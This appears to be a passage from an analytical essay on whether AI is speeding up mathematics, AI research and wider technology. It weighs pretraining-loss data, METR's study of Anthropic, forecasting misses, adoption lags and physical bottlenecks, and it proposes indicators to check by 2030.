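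Not long before, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, that the models had not really solved problems that needed creativity. That was a reasonable description at the time but was out of date within months.

The count measures how fast AI is working through a stock of problems that mathematicians built up over generations, so some of the surge will be a one-off. A better sign of lasting acceleration would be AI posing and answering new questions that other mathematicians go on to use. Mathematical results are also slow to lead to new machines. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects some once people understand the ideas in them. Even if mathematics advanced a hundred times faster, it would do little for a field such as medicine,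 where progress rarely depends on a missing theorem.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI

AI research comes closest to the accelerating case, because better AI directly adds to the research effort. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year from then until November, 7.1 times as fast.

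The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without assuming that research sped up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The loss data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI had made its progress in the second stage of training, where models practise tasks and get rewards for success. The sample of test text was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

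Two broad indices of capability stayed on trend while the loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a note in which METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer answers. A sevenfold speed-up in the loss may overstate the speed-up in what models can do.

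METR has also studied research at Anthropic directly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the gain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central claim.

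The blogger nostalgebraist gives a good rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding assistants were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by a similar amount, in late 2025, and the cause may be the same change in training, made later. Epoch AI also found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. It found none on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts.

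Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop in which AI improves AI into three stages. Better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more research even with a fixed supply of computers, and more research must produce better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the second has barely changed, because researchers need computers to run experiments, and a shortage could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third stage depends on how p compares with b. He works at Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, yet he concludes that the evidence "could still go either way". That seems right, because a single doubling, though large, does not show that the next will come sooner.

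### Forecasts that were too slow

Over the past two years, people forecasting AI have mostly underestimated its progress, the opposite of the mistake futurists made in the 1960s. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
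| Todd: 23% on a hard coding test by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, median: an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank solved by about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, did worst. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he went wrong mainly by assuming that the faster progress after 2024 might fall back to its old rate. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or jobs by now.

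Todd has long argued that powerful AI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to score. Most of the misses also share a single cause, an unexpected change in pace. But the misses are large, and the last row is a reason to be cautious about long-range expert forecasts, because something experts expected to take 30 years happened in less than two.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), shows how unstable AI researchers' forecasts are. In one year, the median date they gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A forecast that shifts by 48 years in one year is of very little use for predicting 2126. The 69-year gap between the two answers is odd, since a machine that can do every task could do every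 job. The AI researchers may have been allowing for slow adoption, or may not have noticed the conflict.

### Slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that faster progress in AI research will quickly change the wider world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electric motors, because firms have to reorganise their work and learn where they can trust AI. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a guide to the essay published later in 2025, they explained that calling AI "normal" does not mean that its effects will be small or predictable.

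AI adoption has moved faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, most of them thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. That is still a small share three years after ChatGPT's release, and if it doubled every year, it would take about three more years to reach half.

Software gives the clearest measure of the gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. A rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl stated in 1967 explains how this can happen. If a share s of a job becomes f times faster and the rest stays the same, then

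overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/f)

If coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs, s would be about 0.36. That would mean coding was about a third of the work of a release, and programmers spent the rest of their time on tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. The estimate is rough, because the 180 percent rise in coding activity is the top of a range, and AI is starting to take over reviewing and testing too.

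To fit a century of progress into a decade, research and development as a whole would have to run ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if no more than a tenth of the work stays at its present speed.

### Experiments, construction and law

Fields differ greatly in how much of their work consists of thinking.

| Field | What people still have to wait for |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Computing time, and somebody to use the result |
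| Computer chips | Factories that take years to build |
| Medicines | Trials in patients, then approval |
| Treatments for ageing | Patients growing old |
| Power stations and railways | Permits and construction |

Developing a new technology can involve much more waiting than designing, as the Covid vaccines show. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. Regulators authorised it in December, after about eleven months of trials and manufacturing. Faster design could have saved at most two days. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years, but governments shortened the process by paying companies to run trials at the same time instead of one after another, and to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Money and urgency can therefore remove much of the waiting,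 though not all of it.

Some delays in research can't be removed. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 80 must wait thirty years or find something that changes sooner and reliably predicts the outcome. Running more trials at once doesn't shorten any of them. Better simulations might reduce the wait, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count on this to some extent, but researchers would have to check the simulations against real patients before trusting them.

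The benefit of faster design depends partly on how long a technology takes to build. Cheap, small, factory-made things such as solar panels could benefit quickly, since a manufacturer can try a new version within months. Reactors take most of a decade to build, so engineers see only a few generations of them in a career. Robots might eventually speed up both, but building the robots will also take time.

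Law can hold a technology back after engineers have developed it, as the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land did. It can also slow research itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. He published OpenAI's loss data as part of the proposal. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded by publishing that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also wants shared measures, but notes that the loss leaves out the second stage of training. If companies or governments adopt such limits, the pace of AI research will depend partly on a political choice, which no one can predict from a trend line or the equation.

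### What to watch for by 2030

Four years is long enough to test several of these claims. The most informative result would be a second speed-up at one company. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's pace doubled once, when it adopted a new way of training, and should now hold steady. If AI is driving its own progress and p is greater than b, the pace should double again, and sooner. A second doubling would be stronger evidence of this if the company's supply of computers were growing no faster than before, since extra computers could produce the same result. If gw is right about the loss data, the loss should return to a slow decline once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed work. If it is still falling by about 0.15 a year in 2029, a backlog cannot explain the decline.

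Prices would show whether faster research is reaching physical technology, but solar prices alone are too noisy. If they started falling twice as fast, the logarithm of the price would be 0.40 below the old trend by 2030, but random shocks over four years have a standard deviation of 0.30. Averaging over 50 technologies with similar noise reduces the standard error to about 0.04, so even a 25% speed-up would be detectable. Farmer and Lafond already have 53 such series. A shock that hits many prices at once, such as a trade war, would make the result less reliable, so researchers would need to adjust for energy prices and tariffs.

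AI's effect on new medicines will take longer to appear, because most of the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 are already in trials. An earlier sign would be a change in the share of drugs that pass mid-stage trials, the first real test of whether they work, which has long been about 30 percent. If 45 of the first 100 drugs designed by AI passed, the increase would probably not be due to chance. Companies would then need fewer trials for each success, even though each trial would take as long as before.

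American productivity growth is the measure closest to Gordon's argument, and the easiest to misread. Its yearly rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so a four-year average has a standard error of about 0.6. A rise from 1.5 to 3 percent would stand out from this variation, but a rise to 2 percent would not. No rise by 2030 would be weak evidence against a speed-up in technology, because factories had electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity jumped.

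Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should lead people to drop the slower forecasts: AI systems finishing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Both could well happen before 2030. If they do, but the 50 price series stay on their old trends and 30 percent of new drugs still pass mid-stage trials, progress will have sped up only in software, and forecasters could keep using the old lags for anything that people have to build or test on patients. If the prices also start falling faster, those lags will be a poor guide to 2050, let alone 2126.
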